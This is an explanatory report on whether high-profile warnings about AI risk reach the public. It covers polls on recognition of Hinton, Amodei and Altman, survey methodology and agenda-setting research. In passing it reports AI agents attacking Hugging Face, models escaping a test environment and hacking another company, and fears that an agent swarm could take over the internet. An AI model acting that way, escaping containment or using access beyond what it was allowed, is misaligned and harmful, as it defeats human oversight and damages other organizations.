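# Public awareness of AI risk and the effect of high-profile warnings on public attention

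## What counts as awareness, attention and concern

Since 2023, scientists who helped create modern AI and heads of the companies that sell it have publicly warned that it could escape human control or even cause human extinction. This report examines whether the public notices such warnings and keeps noticing them. Polls measure different things: whether people know a scientist's name, whether they say they are worried, and whether AI comes to mind without prompting. A warning might change one of these without changing the others. Most of the evidence is American, including the two older studies of news coverage that much later work relies on.

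A high-profile warning is a public statement, such as an open letter, an essay or a resignation, in which a well-known or authoritative person or group says that AI poses a serious risk. Many of these warnings concern existential risk from AI, the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently removes humanity's control over its future.

### Who warned, and of what

The main warnings by researchers and company heads came in two clusters, one in the spring of 2023 and one between July and September 2026.

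- March 2023, the pause letter. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signers, among them the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, wrote that laboratories were racing to build systems that nobody could reliably control.
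- May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google. Hinton's work on neural networks underlies the present AI boom, and he won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024. He gave up his post as a Google vice president so that he could speak freely about the dangers, as the South Korean broadcaster SBS recounted in *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실"* (2026).
- May 2023, the extinction statement. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), another nonprofit, published a single sentence in which the signers ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Hinton and Bengio signed, and so did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.
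- July 2026, the employees' letter. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) a day after its publication, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They wrote that AI systems might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing that progress.
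- September 2026, an essay by Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves) had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He feared that within 6–12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet. In a sequel dated November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he outlined legislation that would include speed limits on AI's self-improvement.
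- 16 September 2026, Hinton's briefing of Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders convened a private session with Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, an investigator of the Hugging Face attack, as Stan (2026) had announced in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. Asked how long lawmakers had to act, Hinton answered "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year," a remark that appears in NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026).

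Between the two clusters, in October 2025, came a statement against building superintelligence that celebrities signed alongside scientists.

Experts who have issued warnings about AI have taken different positions. The signers of the 2023 pause letter asked for a stop, while the July 2026 signers wanted the means to slow down if that became necessary. The Decoder noted in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* that the 2026 text does not call for a stop or a pause. Some of the 2026 signers doubted even this milder request. Danny Sawyer of Google commented that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking. Amodei, who now wants to slow down, wrote that the idea made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from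 the extra time. A survey question about whether people have "heard experts warn about AI" therefore covers several positions that the experts themselves dispute.

### Five things that polls can measure

Reports on public opinion often merge five things: knowing the speaker, knowing the claim, attention, worry, and wanting the government to act. Pollsters measure knowledge of the speaker as name recognition, which is the share of people who say they know of a person or, on a stricter test, can say what that person is known for. Someone can know the claim without having heard of the person who made it. Public attention means what people look at, search for and talk about. Part of it is salience, or how prominent an issue is in people's minds compared with other issues. Pollsters often measure salience by asking for the most important problem facing the country.

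Survey results depend a good deal on how the question is worded. Prompted concern is the share of respondents who say they are worried when the question names the risk. Unprompted awareness is the share who mention AI in response to an open question, such as what could cause human extinction. This is a much harder test because respondents have to think of AI themselves.

Denise, a hypothetical poll respondent, sees a clip of Hinton collecting his Nobel Prize. She would now tell a pollster that she knows his name, but she thinks he invented chatbots and has no idea that he is afraid of them. Later, her nephew tells her that some scientists expect AI to wipe out humanity. She can repeat the claim but can't name a scientist who holds it. When her employer brings in scheduling software, she reads about AI every evening for two weeks, mostly out of curiosity. She is paying more attention to AI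 but is no more worried about it. A pollster then asks her to name the country's most important problem, and she says grocery prices. Two questions later, the pollster asks how concerned she is that AI could cause human extinction. She thinks of her nephew and answers "very."

Denise wants safety tests for AI because she wants them for everything, and she held that view before she had heard of any danger from AI. Her brother is more frightened than she is but opposes regulation because he expects Washington to do it badly. Polls are therefore weak evidence that a warning has frightened anyone if they only show strong support for AI rules, and weak evidence of demand for rules if they only show fear.

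### From a statement to a priority

For a warning to move AI up people's list of important problems, journalists have to cover it, and people have to come across the coverage and remember some of it. People who remember the warning may still not consider AI a more important problem than they did before.

Some statements give the public little information. Hinton spoke to members of Congress in a closed meeting, so everyone else had to rely on what he and the legislators told reporters afterward. His audience was also unrepresentative of Congress. SBS reported that Sanders had invited both parties but that almost everyone who came was a Democrat.

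Coverage is scarce as well. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw (1972) wrote in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* that a newspaper uses only about 15 percent of the material available on a given day. Journalists can also alter a message as they pass it on. In *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, Gold (2026) reported for CNN that the July signers had urged the government to slow AI development. They had asked for tools that would make slowing possible, so even readers who remembered her report perfectly would have misunderstood the request slightly.

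Next, people have to see the story, and researchers cannot find out who did simply by asking. Larry Bartels explained in *Messages Received* (1993) that errors in people's reports of their own media exposure can produce false correlations with their political opinions, especially when the question names a specific issue. Someone already anxious about AI may be quicker to recall "a letter from some scientists," and the letter could then look like the cause of a worry that existed before it.

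A poll taken three months after a letter warning about AI captures only what people still remember, which may be a face or a vague unease. When people rank issues by priority, AI can rise only if something else falls. An issue that rises may soon fall again, a pattern that the economist Anthony Downs called the issue-attention cycle.

A warning loses part of its audience at each step from exposure to concern, and the losses compound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 percent of adults come across a warning, half of those take in the claim, half of those still remember it when a pollster calls, and one in five of those who remember now puts AI at the top of the list. The share of adults who put AI first would rise by 2 percentage points.

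### How coverage makes an issue important

Researchers have long studied the last part of this chain, which they call agenda-setting. Coverage of an issue makes people think it is important, whatever their opinion of it. Someone who sees AI on the front page for a month may decide that it is a major issue and also that the alarm about it is nonsense.

McCombs and Shaw carried out the founding study in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. They interviewed 100 registered voters who had not yet definitely decided how to vote, because they expected these voters to be the most open to campaign information. Each voter named the main things they were concerned about and thought the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. The question thus combined worry, priority and government action in a single answer. Over nearly the same weeks,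 they coded the political content of the town's nine main news sources: five newspapers, two newsmagazines and two television networks. They then compared the emphasis the media gave each main issue with the emphasis voters gave it.

Voters' priorities matched those in the news almost perfectly. The correlation was +.967 for major news items and +.979 for minor ones, where +1 means that two quantities rise and fall together exactly. McCombs and Shaw also checked whether voters who leaned toward a candidate were echoing only the news about their own side. In 18 of 24 comparisons, these voters' priorities were closer to the news as a whole.

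These numbers are weaker evidence than they look. The correlation is calculated across issues, not people, and the paper's tables list only five main issues, so the result rests on a handful of data points. More seriously, a correlation at one moment cannot establish whether the press influenced readers or readers influenced the press. Editors might have been printing what readers already cared about, or both might have been responding to the same events, such as the war in Vietnam and disorder at home. McCombs and Shaw conceded that their correlations did not prove agenda-setting, but argued that the rival explanations were less plausible. They wrote that journalists and their audiences usually differ in what they find newsworthy, so a near-perfect match would be remarkable if editors were just catering to readers, and that voters had hardly any way to follow national politics except through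 the media.

That second reply applies only partly to AI. Few people can observe an experiment in an AI laboratory, but many use chatbots and can form a view of the technology without relying on journalists. The problem of shared events is acute for AI. The July 2026 letter appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company, and both Amodei and Hinton pointed to that incident in September. If attention to AI rose in those months, a simple before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the rise was due to the warnings and how much to the hack.

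An experiment can test whether news coverage changes public concern, because the researcher decides who sees what. Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982), in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, paid residents of the New Haven area $20 to watch the evening news at Yale over four days, supposedly to help evaluate news programs. They had secretly edited the recordings. In the first experiment, 13 people saw four stories, totaling 18 minutes, about weaknesses in American defenses, and 15 people saw newscasts with no defense stories. Everyone rated eight national problems before the first broadcast and again 24 hours after the last.

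Defense rose from sixth place to second among those who saw the defense stories and stayed where it was in the other group. In a second experiment, with 44 people in three groups, defense again rose among those who saw stories about it (sixth to fourth), as did pollution (fifth to second). Inflation did not move despite 21 minutes of stories. The researchers attributed this to a ceiling effect, because participants' average score for inflation was already 18.5 out of 20 at the start. In *News That Matters*, Iyengar and Kinder later reported the same general pattern from a longer series of experiments and from opinion surveys.

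People who recalled more of the stories did not shift more. A viewer may therefore come to rank a problem higher without being able to say why, and a poll asking who remembers a particular letter about AI could miss part of its effect. Viewers who mentally argued against the stories shifted less, and they tended to know more about politics.

The study also complicates the case of Denise. Iyengar and colleagues asked participants how important each problem was, how much they cared about it, how much they talked about it, and whether the government should do more about it even if that meant higher taxes. The answers were so closely correlated that the researchers added them into one score. The five kinds of response can vary independently, but they sometimes rise and fall together, and only separate questions can show which has happened.

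This experiment is much stronger evidence of causation than a correlation, but the groups were tiny. The researchers randomly assigned whole viewing sessions of five to ten people rather than individuals, so only a few units were randomized. The design also doesn't test whether a warning gets covered or whether people choose to watch the coverage. Participants were paid to watch repeated coverage, whereas an open letter has to attract both coverage and viewers. The researchers also said they did not know how long the effect lasted beyond a day.

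### Margins of error and weighted samples

Nearly every figure on public awareness comes from a sample. A pollster who interviews 1,000 randomly chosen adults will get a slightly different answer from one who interviews another 1,000, by the luck of the draw. The margin of error describes the size of that luck: if pollsters repeated the survey many times, about 95 results in 100 would land within the margin of the true figure. For a simple random sample it is

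1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of people interviewed. With 1,000 people and an answer of 50 percent, the margin is about 3.1 percentage points either way. For a subgroup of 250 it is 6.2 points. It shrinks for rare answers, to about 1.4 points when 5 percent of 1,000 people give them.

Samples are also unrepresentative because some kinds of people answer surveys more readily than others. Pollsters correct for this by weighting, or counting some respondents more heavily so that the sample matches the population. Suppose that 60 percent of adults but only 40 percent of respondents have no college degree. The pollster counts each respondent without a degree as one and a half people and each graduate as two-thirds of a person. If 30 percent of the graduates and 10 percent of the other respondents have heard of a particular scientist, the overall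 figure is 22 percent before weighting and 18 percent after.

In this example, weighting widens the margin of error on a 50 percent answer from 3.1 points to about 3.3. It corrects only for traits the pollster has measured. If people who are interested in AI are more likely to finish a survey about AI, whatever their schooling, the weighted figure for awareness will still be too high, and the margin of error does not account for that bias.

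A comparison of a poll taken before a warning with one taken after it is subject to sampling error from both. With 1,000 people in each poll and answers near 50 percent, a change has to exceed roughly 4.4 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The 2-point rise in the invented example above would be too small to distinguish from chance if prompted concern went from 50 to 52 percent. It would be just large enough to detect if an answer to an open question about the country's most important problem went from 2 to 4 percent.

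## Polls on who knows the people giving the warnings

About half of American adults say they are familiar with Dario Amodei, while about one in fourteen can say who Geoffrey Hinton is. Those figures come from different tests of name recognition, and the choice of test greatly affects the results. Measured recognition of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is nearly twice as high on the easiest test as on the hardest. Nearly all the polls below are American, and they cover company heads much more thoroughly than scientists.

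### What people say they know

In April 2026 the polling company Verasight asked 2,000 U.S. adults for their opinion of several technology executives. Respondents could answer "not familiar with this person." *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is* (2026) reports that half gave that answer for Amodei. Verasight published the results for three other executives in *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026), *Many Americans don't know who Jensen Huang is* (2026) and *Americans have a negative view of Elon Musk* (2026). Huang heads Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use.

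| Percent of U.S. adults | Not familiar | Neither favorable nor unfavorable | Favorable | Unfavorable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | 50.2 | 24.0 | 12.5 | 13.3 |
| Jensen Huang | 44.7 | 25.3 | 18.0 | 11.9 |
| Sam Altman | 30.6 | 23.9 | 17.7 | 27.8 |
| Elon Musk | 2.4 | 16.2 | 34.1 | 47.3 |

The people in the second column are hard to classify. Someone might answer "neither" because they know Amodei's name but have no opinion of him, or because they would rather not admit that they do not know who he is. Only 26 percent of adults knew Amodei if everyone in that column was hiding ignorance, but 50 percent did if nobody was. The same reasoning gives a range of 46 to 69 percent for Altman. Even the lower figures could be too high, because Verasight printed the company beside each name, as in "Dario Amodei (Anthropic)," and a respondent who disliked AI companies could have rated someone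 they had never heard of.

YouGov, another polling company, uses a simpler measure it calls fame, which is the share of people who have heard of someone. Its *Sam Altman fame & popularity tracker* is based on quarterly surveys of between 1,125 and 1,547 U.S. adults. In May 2026, YouGov put Altman's fame at 46 percent, compared with 68 percent for Xi Jinping, the president of China. It put Musk's at 95 percent that spring.

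Both companies rely on people's own reports of what they know, yet their figures for Altman differ by 23 points, most likely because of the wording. Verasight showed respondents OpenAI's name and counted them as unfamiliar only if they said they were.

### What people can identify

The AI researcher Leo Gao described a stricter test in a March 2026 post, nablatheta's *My hobby*. He had been arguing with friends in San Francisco about how much their circle differed from everyone else. To settle the argument, he asked 38 people at NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, what "AGI" stands for (artificial general intelligence), and only 63 percent could tell him. He then paid an online polling service to ask ordinary Americans questions, including whether they knew certain people and what those people were known for.

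Thirty-six percent of respondents correctly identified Altman as an entrepreneur. Another 59 percent had not heard of him or could not say what he was known for, and 5 percent thought he was a musician, an actor or a member of Congress. By the same method, 91 percent could identify Musk and 7 percent could identify Hinton.

Gao did not name the pollster, because its terms of service forbid customers to publish results alongside its name, and he gave neither the sample size nor the date of these questions. He acknowledged that readers have to take his word for the numbers. Even with only 300 respondents, the margin of error on Hinton's 7 percent would be about 3 points, so at most around one adult in ten would know him. The respondents answered internet polls in exchange for gift cards and may be more interested in technology than most people, which weighting cannot fix.

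Lucky guesses are a smaller problem. If respondents chose from a list of occupations, as the wrong answers suggest, some must have picked "entrepreneur" by chance. But only 5 percent chose one of the three wrong occupations, so guessing probably added no more than one or two percentage points to the share who identified Altman correctly.

A respondent could pass this test without knowing that Altman runs an AI company or that he signed the 2023 extinction statement. Someone who knows Hinton's name but not his fears about AI might pass the test for Hinton if "scientist" were the right answer. So probably fewer than 7 percent of Americans know Hinton as someone who warns about AI.

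Two further polls show how much the answer options matter. Tech Oversight, an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, published both. *National Survey Results* (Public Policy Polling, 2025) surveyed 541 registered voters by text message and landline in June 2025. The second poll, which Tech Oversight (2026) released in January, had about 1,800 respondents. Neither offered a neutral answer, so respondents had to take a side or say they weren't sure or had no opinion.

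| Test of whether people know Sam Altman | Pollster | Percent who pass |
|---|---|---|
| Did not choose "not familiar" when shown his name and company | Verasight, April 2026 | 69 |
| Gave an opinion, no neutral answer on offer | Public Policy Polling, June 2025 | 64 |
| Gave an opinion, no neutral answer on offer | Tech Oversight, January 2026 | 56 |
| Gave a favorable or unfavorable opinion, neutral answer on offer | Verasight, April 2026 | 46 |
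| Had heard of him | YouGov, May 2026 listing | 46 |
| Could say what he is known for | Gao, published March 2026 | 36 |

Opinion questions are a poor guide to name recognition in both directions. Some people recognize a name but have no opinion of the person. In YouGov's April survey, *Favorability of People and Countries* (2026), 5 percent answered "don't know" when asked for their opinion of Donald Trump, though they had surely heard of him. The figure for the conspiracy broadcaster Alex Jones was 44 percent, the same as the share with no opinion of Altman in Tech Oversight's January poll.

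Some people give pollsters an opinion of someone they don't know. When Public Policy Polling asked voters about "Google CEO Sundar Pichai," 72 percent gave an opinion, compared with 64 percent for Altman. Pichai gets far less publicity than Google, so many of these voters were probably rating the company.

### Why people claim to know names they don't

Some survey respondents say they know a person or thing they don't, which is called over-claiming. They probably do this mostly because they are unsure and dislike looking uninformed, not because they are lying. "Geoffrey Hinton" sounds like a name they could have come across, so they lean toward yes. A follow-up question removes some of these people from the count.

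The public relations firm Edelman asked 10,000 people in ten countries to name any chief executive, without giving them a list. According to Fortune's *Most people can't name a single CEO* (2016), 48 percent said they could not and another 12 percent gave a wrong answer, for a total of 60 percent. The failure rate in the general population was probably higher, because Edelman had included extra people with degrees, high incomes and a habit of following the news, who made up half the sample in the United States and China.

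Follow-up questions also produce errors. They exclude people who have come across a name but forgotten whose it is. Online respondents can look the person up before answering and so appear better informed than they are.

Pollsters can add an invented name to a list to see how many people claim to recognize it. *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026) reports a survey of 2,187 registered voters that Caltech ran with YouGov in March 2026. The survey listed ten real companies and a fictional one called Moros, and asked which of them people had heard of. Only 1.8 percent ticked Moros.

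Over-claiming at this rate matters little for the better-known companies on the list, but more for the obscure ones. Fifteen percent of voters said they had heard of xAI, Musk's AI company. If voters who had never heard of xAI ticked it as readily as they ticked Moros, about a tenth of those claims would be false. The check is fairly weak, since few people would think they ought to know Moros. More people might claim to recognize a plausible personal name, so 1.8 percent may understate over-claiming in polls about scientists.

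### Companies and products are better known than people

At least 92 percent of the Caltech voters had heard of each large technology company (Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Apple and Meta). Fewer had heard of the AI companies, and awareness of them varied widely between groups.

| Company | Percent who had heard of it | Men ahead of women | Postgraduates ahead of high school or less | Democrats ahead of Republicans |
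|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 74 | 8.5 points | 20 points | 10 points |
| Nvidia | 54 | 25.5 points | 25 points | 7 points |
| Anthropic | 47 | about 12 points | 26 points | 20 points |
| DeepSeek (China) | 42 | about 12 points | about 12 points | 8 points |
| xAI | 15 | about 12 points | about 12 points | no substantial gap |

Voters aged 65 and over were 8 to 14 points more likely than those aged 18 to 30 to know the big technology companies, but the younger group was more likely to know the AI companies, by 13 points for OpenAI and 29 for DeepSeek. Over-claiming could explain a little of the younger group's lead, because they were also about 3 points more likely to tick Moros, but it can hardly explain a gap of 29 points.

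Forty-two percent of voters polled by Caltech had heard of DeepSeek, compared with 31 percent of the 1,690 adults in Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026). This may be because voters are more attentive than adults in general.

Anthropic's 20-point party gap is the largest in the table. Alvarez and colleagues did not ask how people had heard of a company, but they mentioned that Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense had been making headlines. The company had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards on its technology (Axios, 2026). Democrats may have followed the dispute more closely. If so, the dispute raised Anthropic's recognition among them more than its warnings about AI had, although only an earlier poll with the same question could confirm this.

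Products are better known than the companies behind them. In Verasight's June survey, 90 percent of adults had heard of ChatGPT, with almost no difference by age. Fifty-one percent had heard of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, the same share as for xAI's Grok. Since only 15 percent of voters in Caltech's survey recognized the name xAI, most people who have heard of Grok presumably know the product's name or Musk's but nothing about the company. More people know ChatGPT than OpenAI, and more know OpenAI than its chief executive, Sam Altman. A warning from "the head of the company that makes ChatGPT" would therefore mean something to many people who had never heard of Altman.

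### Recognition after the September warnings

These recognition figures all predate September 2026, when Amodei published his essay and Hinton briefed members of Congress, so they cannot show whether either man became better known as a result. The polls also leave out most of the scientists who have issued warnings, including Yoshua Bengio. They have no figure for Eliezer Yudkowsky either, a writer who has argued for about two decades that advanced AI could kill everyone.

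Verasight's April survey would make a good baseline for tracking how many people know of Amodei. If the company asked another 2,000 adults the same question and the share unfamiliar with him fell by more than about 3 points, the change would be hard to attribute to chance. Gao's figure for Hinton is a much weaker baseline because outsiders can't calculate its margin of error. If a later poll found that 10 percent recognized Hinton, the cause might be the September publicity or just a different panel of respondents.

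### Trust in the people who are known

Recognition helps a speaker only if people tend to believe them. In August 2026 the broadcaster CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab asked Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted nine technology leaders to act responsibly on AI. Most respondents distrusted each of them. TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* (2026) reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft came first with 35 percent, followed by Altman with 31, Musk with 30, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta with 29, Pichai with 26 and Amodei with 24. Only the two leaders of Palantir, a data company that works for the military and the immigration authorities, scored lower.

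The poll had 1,088 respondents, according to unwire.hk's *美國年輕人集體不信任 AI 巨頭 Alex Karp不信任率高達 81% 居首* (2026), which also listed the share who distrusted each leader. Trust and distrust add up to roughly 100 percent for each leader, so respondents apparently couldn't answer that they didn't know. This makes Amodei's result hard to interpret, because half of all adults had been unfamiliar with him four months earlier. Unless nearly all young people had learned who he was since then, many of those who distrusted him didn't know him and were judging him by his job.

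The April figures support that reading. Among adults who had an opinion of Amodei, nearly as many viewed him favorably as unfavorably, while those with an opinion of Altman were clearly more unfavorable than favorable. In August, however, young people trusted Altman more than Amodei. The reversal could come from making people who don't know Amodei give an answer, from the age difference between the two samples, or from the news between the two polls that both companies' AI agents had broken into other organizations' systems.

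Even polls taken within two weeks of each other differ on how hostile the public is toward AI executives. In early May, co/efficient surveyed 1,566 registered voters for Veleonis, a consultancy that advises executives on public opinion and so has some commercial interest in finding a problem. In Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026), Amodei's net rating (favorable minus unfavorable) was −33, Altman's −51 and Zuckerberg's −66. Net ratings calculated from Verasight's April figures were −1 for Amodei and −10 for Altman.

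Opinion is unlikely to have moved that far in two weeks. Co/efficient contacted registered voters by text message and landline, as did Public Policy Polling, which had Altman at −36 the year before. People who reply to such polls may be more political and more hostile to the industry. The order of the names is more reliable than the levels, because Amodei rates above Altman in both spring polls and Altman rates above Zuckerberg in every opinion poll here that covers both.

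Ratings of the companies conflict as well. In May 2026, a survey by Axios and the pollster Harris ranked Anthropic 15th and OpenAI 68th for reputation among the 100 most visible brands in the United States. In the Veleonis survey that month, voters with a negative view of each company outnumbered those with a positive view by at least 20 points. The two surveys could be consistent if the Harris ratings came mainly from people who already knew the companies, since those people may think better of Anthropic than people reacting to the word "AI."

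But ignorance does not explain all the distrust. The polling company Morning Consult tracks more than 3,000 brands and adjusts its distrust scores for how many people know each one. Laughlin (2026) reported in *AI Trust Report 2026* that AI was the tenth most distrusted of 198 categories on that measure.

None of these pollsters asked people to choose between scientists and company heads, and the closest evidence is about who should make the rules. In the Public Policy Polling survey, only 7 percent of voters trusted technology executives most to decide policy on issues such as AI, compared with 28 percent for state governments and 24 percent for the federal government, while 41 percent were not sure. In the CNBC poll, 36 percent of young people wanted an independent body of experts to set the rules for AI, and 40 percent preferred the federal government. Since many Americans would let independent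 experts make the rules and very few would leave them to executives, they would probably also believe Hinton sooner than Altman. However, people could accept an expert body as a regulator without believing one scientist's prediction.

### Whether a warning needs a famous speaker

Hardly anyone in these polls knows who Hinton is, which gives some support to the conclusion that his warnings can't have moved the public. If 1,000 adults read the same report of a warning by Hinton, about 70 of them would know who he is. Even if that knowledge made those readers 20 percentage points more likely to accept the warning, acceptance in the whole group would rise by only 1.4 points, too little for an ordinary poll to detect.

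Readers rarely see these names without a description. SBS and NDTV Profit both called Hinton the "godfather of AI" in their headlines about the September briefing. A reader who has never heard of him can also learn from the label "Nobel laureate" that he is eminent. The polls suggest that people readily use such labels. Far more people claim some familiarity with Altman when they see "OpenAI" beside his name, and voters were willing to rate Pichai when he was described as the head of Google.

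A label can also make people trust a speaker less. When three-quarters of young people said they distrusted Amodei, they were probably judging, in large part, the label "head of an AI company." Hinton has an advantage because he no longer works for Google and his usual titles come from science. Fame can have the same effect as a label. Nearly every American knows Musk, who signed the 2023 pause letter, but 47 percent view him unfavorably, and many of them may have discounted the letter because he signed it.

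News coverage by itself can make people see an issue as more important, as in Iyengar and colleagues' experiments, but a real warning has to get into the news first. Fame may matter most at that stage, and what counts is whether editors know the person giving the warning. The 7 percent of Americans who know Hinton presumably include most technology reporters, so his warnings can reach the front page even though most of the public doesn't know him.

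Low name recognition is weak evidence that a warning failed. But it does mean that for more than nine readers in ten, Hinton's authority depends entirely on the description of him in the headline or caption. Polls can't measure how much that description sways them. Measuring it would take an experiment in which people read the same warning under different names and titles.

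## Polls on what the public knows and fears about AI risk

People can know about the danger Hinton fears without having heard of him. Polls on how many people know of or share his fear have produced figures from 7 to 80 percent. Some of this spread comes from differences between countries and years, but much of it comes from differences in the questions. Most Americans have heard a fair amount about AI, but only a minority think of it when asked what could wipe out humanity, and many more say they are worried when a pollster brings it up.

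### How much people have heard about AI

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of about 1,300 U.S. adults each, mostly the same people. The share who said they had heard, read or seen at least a moderate amount about AI was 78 percent in February and March and 76 percent in June and July. Each figure has a margin of error of 3.5 points, so the surveys show no clear change. Only 23 percent said "a great deal" in the summer, so that share could still rise considerably. But the second survey ended on July 19, before the AI companies' employees published their letter, so it can't show whether the letter had any effect.

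Among people who use AI a lot, 91 percent said they had heard at least a moderate amount about it, compared with 53 percent of people who had not used it in the past month. The share was 20 points higher among adults under 30 than among those 65 and over. The question therefore measures contact with the technology as well as exposure to news about its dangers. It also measures individuals only roughly, since the correlation between people's answers in the two surveys was 0.56.

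About half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI, according to the Pew Research Center report *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026). People could give that answer because they fear for their jobs, their children or the species, so it doesn't show how many have absorbed the claim that AI might cause human extinction.

### Who thinks of AI without a prompt

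The longest-running measure of unprompted awareness comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, an advocacy group that wants the public to know about existential risks. It asks Americans to list the three events they think most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. Anyone who writes "AI," "robots" or "computers" counts as aware, but anyone who writes only "technology" does not. The group's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that the share counted as aware rose from 7 percent in December 2022 to 12 percent in April 2023, 15 percent in April 2024, 24 percent in December 2025 and 34 percent in August 2026.

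The Existential Risk Observatory gives a sample size of 300 for the whole series, but its reports on the first two waves have different numbers. In December 2022 it recruited a combined 500 Americans and Dutch people, and its *Paper summary* does not separate the two nationalities. In April 2023 it recruited 350 Americans, according to its *AI X-risk in the news*. Both times it asked the question before showing participants any news about AI, so the study itself did not give them the idea.

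Chance becomes an unlikely explanation for a change between two waves when the change is larger than

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) / n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) / n₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and n₁ and n₂ the two sample sizes. For the step from 12 to 15 percent, with 300 people each time, this is 1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 / 300 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 300), or 5.5 points.

| Step, assuming 300 people in each wave | Change in points | Change needed to exceed sampling error | Larger than chance would explain? |
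|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 to April 2023 (7% to 12%) | 5 | 4.7 | Yes, barely |
| April 2023 to April 2024 (12% to 15%) | 3 | 5.5 | No |
| April 2024 to December 2025 (15% to 24%) | 9 | 6.3 | Yes |
| December 2025 to August 2026 (24% to 34%) | 10 | 7.2 | Yes |

The actual sample sizes don't change this much. Before rounding, the first step is a rise from 6.9 to 12.3 percent. With 350 people in the second wave, that rise would exceed sampling error if at least about 150 of the 500 people in the first wave were American. Using 350 instead of 300 for April 2023 lowers the threshold for the next step only from 5.5 points to 5.3.

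The only increase within the margin of error is the one over the twelve months that included the extinction statement of May 2023 and Hinton's departure from Google. That increase was 3 points with a margin of 5.5, which is compatible with anything from a small fall to a rise of more than 8 points, so it does not show that the warnings failed. The Existential Risk Observatory would have needed about 1,000 people in each wave to tell a 3-point rise from chance, and even then it could not have separated the effect of the statement from that of other events in the same period.

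The later rises are much harder to dismiss. In its report on the August wave, the group suggests that faster progress in AI and news of AI systems going rogue that summer may have caused the latest rise. It also suggests, more tentatively, that awareness is growing faster. Awareness rose by about 0.45 points a month between April 2024 and December 2025, and has risen by 1.25 points a month since. But the margin of error on that difference of about 0.8 points a month is about 1.1 points, so growth could have been steady.

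#### How far to trust the level

The Existential Risk Observatory warns that the 34 percent figure is not very meaningful by itself, because some participants do not take the question seriously or contradict themselves. The sample may be a bigger problem, because the group recruits through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and does not report weighting the results. A commenter on its first study pointed out that unweighted Prolific samples are quite liberal and educated, and that 74 percent of the site's participants had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

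If that bias stayed the same from wave to wave, the trend would still be accurate even though each wave's estimate was wrong. But the bias may have changed, because people who do paid tasks online probably came across chatbots earlier and more often than most Americans, and their awareness could have grown faster.

The format can also undercount awareness. A respondent who had heard that AI might wipe out humanity would count as unaware if she listed nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic. A reader raised this objection to *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, the Existential Risk Observatory's report on the December wave. The reply was that this hardly matters, since few people have three other serious causes of human extinction in mind.

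A larger British survey with the same kind of question contradicts that reply. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organization that advises charities and funders, asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. Climate change was named by 58 percent, nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction by 42 percent, pandemics by 37 percent, and cosmic events such as asteroids by 25 percent. Only 9 percent named AI, about the same as natural disasters. The overwhelming majority listed three causes, so many people who had heard of the danger from AI could have left it out because they had already given three others.

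Rethink Priorities also used Prolific but weighted its sample by age, ethnicity, gender, region, education and vote at the 2024 election. That makes its 9 percent, with a margin of roughly 1.5 points, the most reliable figure of this kind. According to *Polls and surveys*, a list compiled by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, the Existential Risk Observatory found 19 percent in the Netherlands and the United Kingdom at about the time it found 15 percent in the United States. If 19 percent was twice the true figure for Britain, the American figures might be inflated too. The rise since 2024 is probably real, but the true American level in August 2026 could be well below a third.

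Many more people know about AI than think of it as a danger to the human species. At least 80 percent of the Americans surveyed in the April 2023 wave said they knew ChatGPT, while 12 percent listed AI as such a danger. *The next media fueled moral technology panic* (2025), a Dutch study based on repeated public surveys, also found that people quickly became aware of ChatGPT.

### How many say they are worried when asked

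Polls find more concern when the question mentions the danger. In April 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 U.S. adults how concerned they were about the possibility that AI would cause the end of the human race on Earth. Nineteen percent were very concerned and 27 percent somewhat concerned, 46 percent in all.

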